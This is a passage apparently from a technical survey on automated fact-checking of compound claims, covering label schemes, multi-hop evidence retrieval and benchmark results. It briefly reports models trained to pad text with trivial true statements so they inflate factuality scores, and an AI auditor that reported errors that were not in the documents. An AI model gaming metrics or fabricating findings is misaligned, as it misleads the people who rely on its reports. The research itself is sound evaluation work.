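Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested this dilution most directly in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They collected paragraph-length AI answers to 6,733 queries and had GPT-4o falsify the most important piece of information in each, changing as little else as possible. In one answer, GPT-4o made Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache and left the rest unchanged, including a later mention of the Apache.

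For questions with a single answer, this change lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. Each answer contained about 22 statements, so one extra falsehood should lower the score by about 4.5 points, close to the 6-point drop observed. A reader would notice the error more than the score reflects because the false answer usually came early. A running score for the altered answers therefore began at around 60% and rose as true statements accumulated.

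Wanner and colleagues tried to correct for this by having a model label the statements vital to the question. Precision on the vital statements alone fell much further, from 72.8% to 48.7%. A stricter rule, which flags an answer if any vital statement is unsupported, caught 89.5% of the falsified answers but also flagged 45% of the originals. Not all of those were false alarms, since the originals were also AI-written and could contain real errors. On open-ended requests such as biographies, the rule flagged 73.8% of falsified texts and 52.7% of originals. A biography has no single key fact, and the model marked about 11 statements as vital, compared with about 4 in an answer to a specific question.

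Weighting by importance also helps only when the false detail is important. The wrong year in the War Dogs description could easily be rated as background, and a rule that counts only vital statements would then ignore it.

Padding a text with easy true statements can raise its factuality score by more than its errors lower it. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) falsified each supported statement in a set of biographies with a probability of one half, then added sentences that were trivially true or repeated easy facts. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies had higher FActScores than the clean ones. The team also trained models to write only such padding. A version of Mistral-7B trained on trivial statements scored 83%, compared with 54% for its ordinary biographies, and GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82%.

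The team's CORE filter discards statements that are uninformative or that follow from others. It lowered the scores of Mistral's trivial texts to 36% and GPT-2's to below 1%, while ordinary biographies lost only about 4 points. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which still uses FActScore-style checking, also warns that a model could inflate its accuracy by repeating one correct fact. Filtering removes this kind of padding but keeps true statements that are distinct and informative, so a text with nine of them and one falsehood still scores 0.9.

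Those experiments test the scoring method more than the model's ability to spot an error. A clean test of that ability would keep one false conjunct fixed in a short claim and vary the number of true ones around it. The closest experiments with recent models use long documents, where the effect of surrounding text is mixed.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 36 known errors in scientific papers, giving them either the whole paper or just the page with the error. Seeing only the page raised the recall of OpenAI's o3, the share of errors it found, by 8.5 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick gained about 2 points each, and Qwen 2.5-VL gained nothing. The surrounding text therefore caused o3 to miss some errors, while Qwen had trouble recognising errors even on a single page.

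Models also found errors near the end of financial documents most easily and those in the middle least easily, according to *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026). Even GPT-5 found only half the errors in the English documents, and 57% of the errors it reported were real.

*When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports the sharpest drop. Gemini 3.0 Pro was asked to find 180 errors planted across 60 documents. It found 50% when given one document at a time, 60% in small batches, and only 2.8% in large batches. The sample was too small to distinguish between the first two rates. The model also reported errors that appeared in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel". The drop is weak evidence of dilution, because the model seems not to have fully processed the large batches. It also doesn't explain why the model missed errors in single documents, where reversals of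 meaning were harder to find than absurd insertions. The study recommends limiting batch sizes, putting the text directly into the prompt, and using a program to check every reported error against the source.

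## What label fits a claim when one part cannot be checked?

A compound claim is false if any detail in it is false. If no source mentions one of the details, the claim is harder to label because it may still be true. A wrong label makes a correct verdict count as an error when the fact-checker is tested.

### Combining the labels of the parts

The rule that Hidey and colleagues used for conjunctions gives a result for every pair of labels:

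| | Supported | NEI | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Supported | NEI | Refuted |
| **NEI** | NEI | NEI | Refuted |
| **Refuted** | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |

A sentence on the Bullitt page names Peter Yates as director and Phillip D'Antoni as producer. Given that sentence, "D'Antoni produced Bullitt and Yates directed it" is Supported. "D'Antoni produced Bullitt and disliked the finished film" is NEI, because the sentence confirms that he produced the film but doesn't include his opinion of it. "D'Antoni directed Bullitt and disliked the finished film" is Refuted, because Yates directed it, so the claim is false whatever D'Antoni thought of the film.

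The table matches Stephen Kleene's "strong" three-valued logic, with Supported, NEI and Refuted in place of true, unknown and false. An unknown part leaves the whole claim unknown only if learning whether that part is true could change the result.

The table uses only the labels of the parts, so it doesn't account for conflicts between the parts themselves. Suppose the evidence shows that a race had exactly one winner but doesn't name the person. "Ann won the race" and "Ben won the race" are each NEI, so their conjunction is also NEI according to the table. But Ann and Ben can't both have won, so the evidence refutes the conjunction.

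### When a contradicted detail does not refute the claim

A more common problem arises when a claim describes something without naming it. Jiang and colleagues, who built HoVer, give the example "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director". Their sample evidence states that the English director Christopher Nolan directed The Dark Knight in 2010. (The film came out in 2008, but HoVer's annotators had to judge claims by the supplied evidence.) Bale starred in that film, so the evidence seems to refute the part about the director, and the whole claim would be Refuted according to the table. The right label is NEI, because Bale could have starred in another 2010 film with an American director.

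The error comes from splitting the claim badly. The claim is about "a 2010 movie", but the evidence contradicts the part "an American directed The Dark Knight", which the claim never stated.

"A 2010 movie" is an indefinite description, which any suitable film can satisfy. "The 2010 movie starring Christian Bale" is a definite description, which is meant to pick out exactly one film. If $F(x)$ means that $x$ is a 2010 film starring Bale and $A(x)$ means that an American directed it, the two versions of the claim are

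$$\text{Indefinite: } \exists x\,[F(x) \wedge A(x)]$$

$$\text{Definite: } \exists x\,[F(x) \wedge \forall y\,(F(y) \to y = x) \wedge A(x)]$$

Under the philosopher Bertrand Russell's analysis, the definite version also requires that Bale appeared in only one 2010 film. One 2010 Bale film with an English director is therefore enough to refute it. Refuting the indefinite version requires a complete list of his 2010 films and evidence that none had an American director.

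A writer's choice of "a" or "the" does not reliably show which version they meant. One HoVer claim is that "the film Roger Yuan appeared in" was the first by an American director. It is labelled Supported because Yuan appeared in Shanghai Noon. But the evidence on Yuan lists four films, so the label makes sense only if "the film" means "a film". Conversely, the 2019 attack claim that "a Danish screenwriter" directed The Nice Guys uses "a", but the film has one director, so the facts about that person can settle the claim.

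HoVer's annotators labeled a doubtful claim NEI if it could still be true given the evidence. They could use common sense, such as knowing that people have only one birthplace, but not encyclopedic knowledge. This left plenty of room for disagreement. One claim placed two colleges in Pennsylvania, while the evidence placed them in Vermont and Illinois. Refuting it requires knowing that these are different states, which one annotator may treat as common sense and another as encyclopedic knowledge. Another claim named a different school for the actress Emilia Fox than the evidence did, but she could have attended both.

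### Why HoVer has only two labels

Five annotators labelled each claim that needed a judgement, and Jiang and colleagues kept it only if at least three agreed. They discarded 2,222 claims on which the votes split two, two and one. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. HoVer's kappa was 0.63.

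The team then had another annotator label a sample of 100 claims. The new labels matched the majority label on only 63% of the claims, but agreement rose to 90% when the team combined Refuted and NEI into one label. This means 27 of the 37 disagreements were about whether a claim was Refuted or NEI. The published dataset has only two labels, Supported and Not Supported.

The 63% is lower than the kappa would suggest, because a kappa of 0.63 with three labels means that pairs of annotators agreed at least 75% of the time. The gap probably arose because the team had used the original votes to decide which claims to keep, which raises agreement among those votes but not with a new annotator.

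Combining the labels suits HoVer's main purpose, which is to test search across several documents. It also removes the problem with the Bale claim, which is Not Supported on either reading. However, the combined label doesn't distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention. A fact-checker would publish a correction of the first kind but keep researching the second. The combined label also makes high label accuracy easier to achieve, because a verifier that finds nothing and defaults to Not Supported is right about every false claim.

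Using only two labels, supported and not supported, doesn't remove every dispute, because annotators must still decide when evidence is strong enough to support a claim. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) turned questions from a search engine into claims and had annotators compare them with sections of Wikipedia pages. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.361. Annotators split between supported and neutral on 20,366 sections, between refuted and neutral on 10,778, and between supported and refuted on 6,248. Combining refuted with neutral would have settled only the 10,778 disagreements between those two labels. HoVer's claim writers worked from the evidence itself, which probably made its Supported claims easier to recognise.

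The neutral label also had the lowest agreement in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), a study of whether one sentence follows from another. Kappa was 0.44 for neutral, compared with 0.62 for contradiction and 0.65 for entailment. Many of the study's examples are deliberately ambiguous, so the ranking of the labels is more informative than the kappa values themselves.

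### Keeping three labels in EX-FEVER

*EX-FEVER* (2023) criticises HoVer's two labels as an oversimplification. Its 61,265 claims (33,524 2-hop and 27,741 3-hop) are divided almost equally between Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Info (NEI).

Its annotators wrote a Supported claim from two or three linked Wikipedia pages, then changed the claim or its evidence to produce the other labels, so they didn't have to choose a label for a finished claim. For a Refuted claim, they swapped a name, reversed a comparison or added a negation. For an NEI claim, they usually wrote something unrelated to the evidence, such as that the comics writer Louise Simonson had won a particular award. For about half of the 3-hop NEI claims, they kept the Supported claim and removed one of its documents.

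This procedure avoids many disputes, but mostly by leaving out the difficult cases. A claim unrelated to its evidence is easier to recognise as NEI than "Duff McKagan is an American citizen born in Seattle", where the evidence supports the citizenship but has nothing about the birthplace. Removing a document leaves the claim true, so a verifier that searches all of Wikipedia may find the missing page and answer Supported, which the dataset would count as an error.

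The test results are also hard to interpret. The best system in the paper labelled 73% of claims correctly using documents it had found. A model trained and tested on the annotators' written explanations instead reached 99%, but those explanations often reveal the label, as in the one for the Simonson claim, which begins "There is no information showing".

A model trained on HoVer scored only 45% on EX-FEVER, even when Refuted and Not Enough Info were combined into one label, Not Supported. That label covers two thirds of EX-FEVER's claims, so choosing it every time would have scored about 67%. When given the written explanations, the model scored 34%, about what it would get by answering Supported every time. The model was trained on evidence sentences rather than summaries, so the change of format may explain some of the failure. Even so, accuracy on HoVer's labels was a poor guide to accuracy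 on EX-FEVER's.

### Labels for partly true claims

*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) added a label for partial support. The team took sentences from Wikipedia, split each into smaller claims, and asked annotators whether the web pages cited for the sentence supported each part. A sentence is Supported if all its parts are, Not Supported if none has any support, and Partially Supported otherwise. In the development set, 54.7% of the sentences were Partially Supported and 33.0% were Supported. Partially supported sentences are probably less common in Wikipedia as a whole, because the team removed sentences that were easy to verify or that didn't split into parts.

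Kamoi and colleagues argue that a neutral label isn't very useful for fact-checking because it applies equally to a mostly supported sentence and a wholly unsupported one. WiCE's annotators agreed on its labels about as well as HoVer's annotators did on theirs (WiCE's Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.62). But WiCE's Partially Supported label can apply to a sentence whether one or five of its six parts are unsupported. Eliav and colleagues rejected such a label because it doesn't show whether the unsupported part is false or just unmentioned.

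*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, adds a different label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". It covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. One example is the claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but carbon dioxide emissions rose again in 2018.

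The case for this label is that sources can legitimately disagree, and calling such a claim Supported or Refuted would hide the disagreement. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues found that 15% of their claims had both supporting and refuting sections, often because the claim didn't specify a time or place. A drinking age of 18, for instance, is correct for the United Kingdom but not for the United States. The case against the label is that it combines disagreement between sources, which is a property of the evidence, with cherry-picking, which is a fault in the claim.

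It is easy to mistake a compound claim for one with conflicting evidence. The first AVeriTeC baseline labelled each piece of evidence separately, then called a claim conflicting if it had both supporting and refuting evidence. Under that rule, "D'Antoni produced and directed Bullitt" would be conflicting, although the sources don't disagree and the claim is false. Even with gold evidence, the baseline was right about only 10% of the claims it labelled conflicting. Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute many of the errors to background information that the model mistook for refuting evidence.

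The same mixed claims therefore get very different labels:

| Labelling rule | One part supported, no evidence on the other | One part supported, the other contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Hidey and colleagues | NEI | Refuted |
| HoVer | Not Supported | Not Supported |
| WiCE | Partially Supported | Partially Supported |
| AVeriTeC baseline | Supported, if all the evidence found is supporting | Conflicting |

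Fact-checking organisations often use graded ratings instead. The American site PolitiFact has six, from True to Pants on Fire. Half True is for a partially accurate statement that omits important details or takes things out of context. Mostly False is for a statement that has an element of truth but ignores critical facts. These ratings depend on how much the omitted facts matter, so the labels of the parts alone cannot determine them. PolitiFact has no rating for a lack of evidence, but Voice of San Diego's *Fact Check* has one called "Unfounded", which is separate from its rating for misleading statements.

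In Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), PolitiFact's founder concedes that reducing a complex article to a rating such as Half True is subjective, but defends the ratings as a service to readers who won't read 1,000 words. A co-founder of the rival site FactCheck.org had criticised them as inflexible and too subjective. The wording alone can change the impression a rating gives. W. Gardner Selby of PolitiFact Texas explained that the site replaced "Barely True" with "Mostly False" after readers complained that the old name gave deceptive claims credit for small truths. PolitiFact also renamed its earlier ratings, so claims it had rated "Barely True" became "Mostly False" without any new evidence.

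### How systems handle the rarer labels

Verifiers do very badly on the labels between Supported and Refuted. In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report that the seven competing systems averaged 0.03 out of 1 on claims labelled not enough evidence and 0.02 on claims labelled conflicting. No system scored above 0.1 on either label.

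A correct verdict counts toward these scores only if the system also found enough of the reference evidence, which kept every score low. The averages for Supported and Refuted claims were 0.22 and 0.28. Of the 1,000 claims in the test, only 42 were labelled as having not enough evidence and 17 as conflicting, so the best score on conflicting claims, 0.06, amounts to one correct answer. Some teams never predicted these two labels, which barely lowered their scores because 72% of the claims were Refuted. The contest also limited systems to models that could run on a single graphics processor, so it didn't test the strongest models.

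A smaller check in the same report avoids the problem of missing reference evidence by having people give their own verdicts on the evidence the systems had found. When people judged the evidence insufficient, the systems had agreed only 24% of the time. They had answered Refuted 41% of the time and Supported 30%. When people thought the evidence conflicted, the systems had usually answered Refuted. Agreement was higher when people chose Supported (about 80%) or Refuted (77%).

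### How a disputed label helps an attacker

An attacker in a contest can gain from a disputed label without misleading the verifier. If the attacker submits the Bale claim as Refuted and the verifier answers NEI, the contest records a successful attack even though the verifier was right. HoVer's figures give an idea of how large this effect could be. A verifier that labelled claims exactly as the extra annotator did would have an error rate of 37%, and 27 percentage points of that would come from disagreements over whether a claim is Refuted or NEI. Some of these disagreements would be real mistakes by the verifier, but an attacker who keeps only the claims that verifiers "fail" will also collect many whose labels people dispute.

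Outside a contest, the attacker benefits from vague wording. Suppose a website adds warnings only to Refuted claims. Changing "the 2010 movie" to "a 2010 movie" may change the label from Refuted to Not Enough Info (NEI) and avoid the warning, while most readers take away the same message. If the checker has labels for partial truth, an attacker can also add a true statement to a false one, which can improve the rating from Not Supported to Partially Supported.

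Test designers can reduce these disputes by checking the cases where a model disagrees with the label. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Four language models judged each example, and at least one disagreed with the published label on about 40% of them. Three model-based checks then examined whether the dissenting model's reasoning was complete, coherent and faithful. That left 344 examples, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

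Only 68 of the 344 reviewed examples were model errors. Another 117 (6.7% of the whole collection) had the wrong label, and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. Both percentages are minimums, because nobody reviewed the examples on which all four models agreed with the label. Even with HoVer's two labels, 19 of its 300 examples were ambiguous.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the verifiers' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. On the ambiguous examples, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 against the original labels, and MiniCheck had 30.9. These scores are low partly because the group included only examples where some model had disagreed with the label. They still show how a modest number of disputed labels can make a stronger verifier look weaker.

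HoVer dropped claims with split votes, and AVeriTeC dropped those on which annotators still disagreed after a second round. Discarding disputed claims makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the claims that real fact-checkers would find hardest. Seo and colleagues instead kept their ambiguous examples as a separate set. A designer can also publish the annotators' individual votes and report accuracy both with three labels and with Refuted and NEI merged into one. If merging them removes most of a verifier's errors, the verifier can usually identify claims that lack support, and a person needs to review its confusions between Refuted and NEI before anyone counts them as failures.

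## Why does evidence search fail as a claim needs more documents?

HoVer is mainly a test of search, so Jiang and colleagues wanted claims whose wording would not lead to all the evidence. Each of the dataset's 26,171 claims requires evidence from two, three or four Wikipedia articles.

### How HoVer takes names out of a claim

Annotators rewrote question-and-answer pairs from HotpotQA, each of which requires two articles, as statements. For example, a question about where the band behind the album *Telos* formed, with the answer Indianapolis, became the claim "Telos was an album by a band formed in Indianapolis". Three other annotators checked each claim against its source, and the team kept it if at least two of them approved.

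To add a hop, an annotator replaced a named entity in the claim with a description from another article. The annotator chose from up to five articles that linked to the entity, then wrote a short phrase based on one sentence from the chosen article. The new claim could not contain the entity's name, but it had to contain the new article's title unless that title included the name. Each extension therefore adds an article that is easy to find, and usually makes a previously easy one harder to find.

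Jiang and colleagues extend one claim from two hops to four. The two-hop version is that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for the 2006 model year, in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series. Checking it requires the articles on Carpentier and the car.

| Version | How the claim refers to the driver | How it refers to the car | Needed articles it doesn't name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | Patrick Carpentier | Ford Fusion | None |
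| 3 hops | The Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season | Ford Fusion | Patrick Carpentier |
| 4 hops | The Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season | The model of car Trevor Bayne drives | Patrick Carpentier, Ford Fusion |

The third hop removes "Patrick Carpentier" from the claim and the fourth removes "Ford Fusion". These names were the best search terms for the articles on the driver and the car. The 4-hop claim still shares "NASCAR Sprint Cup" with Carpentier's article, but also with the articles on his rivals. It shares "2006" and "model year" with the Fusion's article, but many other cars came out that year.

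Other annotators could have extended the same 3-hop claim differently. One version in the paper keeps the Ford Fusion but describes the 1997 CART season by its last race, the Marlboro 500. A verifier then has to use the race to find the season, and the season to find Carpentier. Another version describes NASCAR as the group that held an event at Saugus Speedway, a California racetrack. Without the phrase "NASCAR Sprint Cup Series", the claim shares little with Carpentier's article except the name of the car.

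### What word matching finds

HoVer's baseline searches once, using the claim as the query. It uses TF-IDF, which scores an article by the words and word pairs it shares with the query, giving more weight to rarer ones. The table shows the share of claims whose results included every article needed.

| Results kept | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 42.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Top 10 | 53.4% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
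| Top 25 | 66.2% | 24.9% | 6.8% |
| Top 100 | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a claim with more hops gives the search more chances to miss something. Suppose the search finds each needed article with the same probability $p$, and that finding one has no effect on finding another. The chance of finding all $n$ articles is then

$$P(n) = p^n$$

If $p$ is the chance of finding each article, then $p^2 = 0.80$ at two hops, so $p$ is about 0.89. This predicts success rates of 72% at three hops and 64% at four, far above the observed 39.2% and 15.6%. To match those rates, $p$ would have to drop to 0.73 at three hops and 0.63 at four. Longer claims must therefore depend on articles that are harder to find, on average.

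The missing names are the likely reason. As a rough check, suppose the search still finds a named article 89% of the time, but finds an article whose name the annotators removed with a lower probability $q$. A 3-hop claim has two named articles and one hidden one:

$$p^2 q = 0.392, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \approx 0.49$$

A 4-hop claim with two of each would then succeed $p^2q^2$ of the time, or about 19%, which is fairly close to the actual 15.6%. This calculation simplifies a lot. Many 2-hop claims already leave an article unnamed (the Telos claim doesn't name the band), and in some 4-hop claims the name removed isn't an article title. Longer claims also contain more words that match irrelevant articles, and the average length rises from 19.0 words and punctuation marks at two hops to 31.6 at four. Even so, hidden names explain the figures much better than equal and independent errors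 do.

The earlier system that Hidey and colleagues cite had an even sharper drop on FEVER. It succeeded on 86% of claims that needed one evidence sentence, 17% of those that needed two, and 3% of those that needed three or more. If errors were independent, the success rate would be 74% for two sentences and 64% for three. These figures count sentences, which can come from the same page, so the failures include cases where the system found the right page but chose the wrong sentence.

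People did much better than the baseline model at finding evidence for HoVer claims. On a sample of 100 claims, with unlimited time and access to Wikipedia's own search, they identified exactly the right set of articles for 85.0% of 2-hop claims, 82.4% of 3-hop claims and 65.8% of 4-hop claims. The baseline, which used a BERT model to choose from the top 20 search results, did so for 34.0%, 5.8% and 1.0%. When Jiang and colleagues made sure that the needed articles were among the candidates, its results rose to 50.9%, 28.1% and 26.2%. The model was still poor at choosing articles, but it did almost as well on 4-hop claims as on 3-hop claims.

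An attacker can easily hide a name by replacing it with an accurate description. This barely changes the claim's meaning, but in HoVer the first such replacement halves the success rate of a top-100 search. When the search misses an article the verifier needs, the verifier can't confirm a true claim and often can't refute a false one.

The search figures may understate the problem for false claims, because they cover only Supported claims. A false detail in a description can lead a search away from the right document. In the 2019 attack claim about The Nice Guys, for example, a search for a Danish screenwriter would not find Shane Black, who is American.

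### Searching in rounds

A verifier can look for hidden names by searching, reading the results, and using a name it finds there in the next search. *Baleen* (Khattab, Potts and Zaharia, 2021) illustrates this with a HoVer claim that the most valuable player (MVP) of a game that Red Flaherty umpired later entered the Baseball Hall of Fame.

1. The system searches with the claim and finds Flaherty's article, which lists the World Series he umpired: 1955, 1958, 1965 and 1970.
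2. It adds this information to the query and searches again. The article on the 1965 World Series names Sandy Koufax as MVP.
3. It now has the name that was missing from the claim. A third search finds Koufax's article, which confirms that he is in the Hall of Fame.

An early mistake affects every later query. If the first search returns Robert Flaherty, a film-maker, the system will look for games he never umpired. If the system goes straight to the article on the Hall of Fame, the article will match several words in the claim but won't identify which player to check. The system could also choose the 1958 World Series, whose MVP, Bob Turley, is not in the Hall of Fame. That wouldn't refute the claim, which is about "a game", so the system would have to go back and try another year.

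A benchmark can also penalise a good search. Brooks Robinson, the MVP of the 1970 World Series, is in the Hall of Fame too, so his article would support the claim just as well. A system that used his article instead would still miss the articles on Koufax and the 1965 series that HoVer requires.

To recover from mistakes, a system can keep several possible chains of articles, but the number of chains grows quickly. Following ten candidates at every step produces 10,000 chains after four rounds. Multi-hop dense retrieval (MDR), a system by Xiong and colleagues, keeps only the most promising chains. It represents each query as a vector, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and looks for passages with similar vectors. After reading a passage, it forms a new query and searches again. In Khattab's comparison, MDR's top 20 results contained both needed passages for 82.9% of HotpotQA questions,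 while Baleen's did for 93.3%. The comparison did not extend to HoVer because MDR's public code supported only two hops at the time.

In each round, Baleen retrieves 25 passages, picks out the few sentences that seem most relevant, and adds them to the query rather than maintaining separate chains. This keeps the query short while preserving clues from several passages.

It also scores passages in a way that suits compound claims. An earlier method, ColBERT, represents each word or word fragment in the query as a vector, finds its closest match in the passage, and adds up all the matches. The article on the 1965 World Series then loses out for having nothing about the Hall of Fame, even though it is exactly what the second search needs. Baleen counts only the strongest matches:

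$$S(q,d) = \sum_{i \in T} \max_j \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

Here $q_i$ and $d_j$ are the vectors for the parts of the query and the passage, and $T$ contains the query parts that match best. Baleen calculates a similar score for the sentences it has already collected and adds the two scores.

Training was also difficult because HoVer lists the articles a claim needs but not the order in which to find them. Baleen works out an order from its own searches. In each round of training, it targets the needed passages that it already ranks highly and leaves the rest for later rounds.

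The next table shows the share of Supported claims for which the top 100 results contained all the evidence needed. The figures in brackets are predictions from each system's 2-hop result, assuming that errors are independent.

| System | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching, one search | 80.0% | 39.2% (72%) | 15.6% (64%) |
| ColBERT-Hop | 95.8% | 77.9% (94%) | 47.6% (92%) |
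| Baleen | 97.7% | 93.1% (97%) | 85.1% (95%) |

ColBERT-Hop, Khattab and colleagues' comparison system, also searches in rounds. It uses ColBERT's scoring, carries only the best passage into the next round, and learns the order of searches from a rule based on article titles. It still fails on more than half of the 4-hop claims, so repeated searching is not enough if the system follows the wrong clue. Both of Baleen's main changes to retrieval matter, since its 4-hop result falls from 85.1% to 73.4% if it uses ColBERT's scoring instead, and to 65.6% if it uses the title rule.

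The best evidence that hidden names cause the failure comes from stopping Baleen after fewer rounds of search. It identified exactly the right evidence sentences for only 4.3% of 4-hop claims after one round, 28.4% after two and 33.3% after four. For 2-hop claims, the figure rose only from 40.9% to 47.3%. The system and the claims were the same throughout, so the gain came from reading and searching again.

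Most of the improvement came in the second round, as the Ford Fusion example suggests. A single search with the 4-hop claim could find the articles on the 1997 CART season and Trevor Bayne. Those articles name Carpentier and the Ford Fusion, so a second search could find the rest.

A top-100 result is also a lenient measure of success, because few verifiers pass 100 passages to the model that gives the verdict. The verifier that Pavlíček and colleagues studied passes on at most eight. When Baleen had to choose exactly the right passages, it succeeded on 75.8% of 2-hop claims and 52.6% of 4-hop claims. This was still much better than the original baseline, and it helped raise the HoVer score, which also requires a correct label, from 15.3% to 57.5%.

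### Letting a language model write the queries

Newer systems use a large language model to read the search results and write the next query in ordinary language. Their success depends partly on how well their instructions explain the task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to improve those instructions automatically. It runs the system on practice examples, then has a language model review what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. It tests the new version and keeps it if the system performs better.

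The original instructions for the second search on HotpotQA questions were a single line that named the inputs and asked for a query. GEPA's version in effect described how to search for a bridge entity. It told the model to look for entities that the first results mentioned but the question did not, and to avoid just rephrasing the question. For example, if the first result gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

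*AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests a more targeted method on the same HoVer setup. When the system fails, the method gives one component at a time a hint based on the correct answer, to find which component's instructions need to change. The table shows HoVer results before and after each method rewrote the instructions.

| Study | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 35.3% | 52.3% |
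| Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 46.3% | 51.7% |
| Chu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 52.1% |
| Chu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 64.8% |

A variant of GEPA that combines the best instructions from separate attempts brought GPT-4.1 mini to 56.7%. Better instructions also helped Qwen3-8B, a small open model, far more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself by rewarding good results, brought Qwen3-8B to only 38.7%. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches on HoVer-hard, a version of the task. Their fitted curves level off at 25.0% for the combination and 17.3% for reinforcement learning alone.

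These percentages come from small models, so they probably understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do. They also cannot be compared with Baleen's top-100 figures, which come from a different setup.

The model now seems to matter more than the method for rewriting instructions. With GPT-5-mini, AgentGrad scored 64.8%, less than two points above GEPA in the same study, and the difference is within the margin of error. AgentGrad's hints fixed 67 of 76 initial failures on HotpotQA but only 39 of 66 on HoVer, and giving hints to every component at once fixed no more of the HoVer failures, which suggests a limit to what better instructions can achieve. Instructions optimised on HoVer also carried over poorly to other claims, raising the result on EX-FEVER only from 30.0% to 33.1%.

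### Where the chain breaks

Two studies from 2026 followed searches hop by hop. Both concern question answering rather than claim verification, so their error rates may not apply directly to verifiers, but both kinds of system have to find one fact in order to search for the next.

In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) used MuSiQue, a dataset that breaks each question into simpler ones. Their system had GPT-4.1 mini write a sub-question, retrieve three passages by word matching, and repeat until it could answer. At each hop, they asked the same model whether the passages collected so far contained the fact needed for that hop. Its judgements matched human judgements on 92% of a sample of 200.

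The needed fact was present for 68.5% of first hops, 43.7% of second hops, 30.7% of third hops and 18.5% of fourth hops. Part of this decline may reflect harder questions, since only the longest ones have a fourth hop. But later hops also involve entities that the system can identify only by getting the earlier hops right.

A fact can be missing because the search missed the right passage, or because the passage the dataset marks as correct doesn't state it. Mo and colleagues attribute 47% of the missing facts to the second cause. A stricter count in the same paper, which checks whether the search found the passage for each hop, puts the share at 18% (598 of about 3,260 missing facts). On that count, the second cause affects around 9% of hops at every depth, so it can't explain why later hops do so much worse, but missed passages can.

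Retrieving 20 candidate passages at each hop and using a second model to choose the best three raised the share of correct answers from 51.8% to 60.9%. But adding more passages at every hop lowered accuracy on 3-hop questions by 2.1 points. Adding them only where a trained classifier predicted that a fact was missing raised it by 2.1 points, probably because the model had fewer irrelevant passages to read.

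The other study, *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026), compared 11 language models on chemistry questions with one to four hops. Each model could search up to five times, writing a partial answer before each new query. Its error analysis covered only questions that a model could not answer from memory.

The models answered correctly 77.9% of the time when the search had found something about every hop, but only 49.2% of the time when it had missed at least one. The missing evidence may not account for the whole difference, because harder questions are probably more likely both to have a missing hop and to get a wrong answer. The test for whether a hop had been found was also lenient, since a passage only had to mention the hop's main entity or relationship.

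Following the wrong entity was worse than missing a hop. In some runs, the search kept returning to a chemical that resembled the right one. Accuracy was 30.9% in those runs and 84.8% in the others. This error occurred on 11% of questions with GPT-5 and 24% with Mistral Large.

Models also dropped the names they had just found. GPT-4o's second query left out the key entities from its first partial answer 47.2% of the time. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this mainly as the model abandoning a poor first guess, and the rate fell in later rounds. But their measure can't distinguish a useful change of direction from the loss of an entity needed to find the next document.

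Models also made errors because they stopped searching too soon. Those that answered before they had enough evidence were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 74.2% for those that stopped at a suitable point. GPT-5 was the most prone to this on 3-hop and 4-hop questions, and often answered after a single search.

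## Why do verdicts go wrong when all the evidence is supplied?

A verifier can have every document it needs and still reach the wrong verdict. Tests that supply the gold evidence measure how often this happens. Jiang and colleagues ran one on HoVer's baseline, a BERT model trained on the dataset, and asked people to judge 100 sampled claims using the same evidence. The table shows the percentage accuracy of both, and of a model that saw only the claim.

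| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with gold evidence | 92.6 | 88.4 | 87.2 |
| BERT, with gold evidence | 79.8 | 83.5 | 78.6 |
| BERT, claim only | 57.5 | 67.7 | 63.6 |

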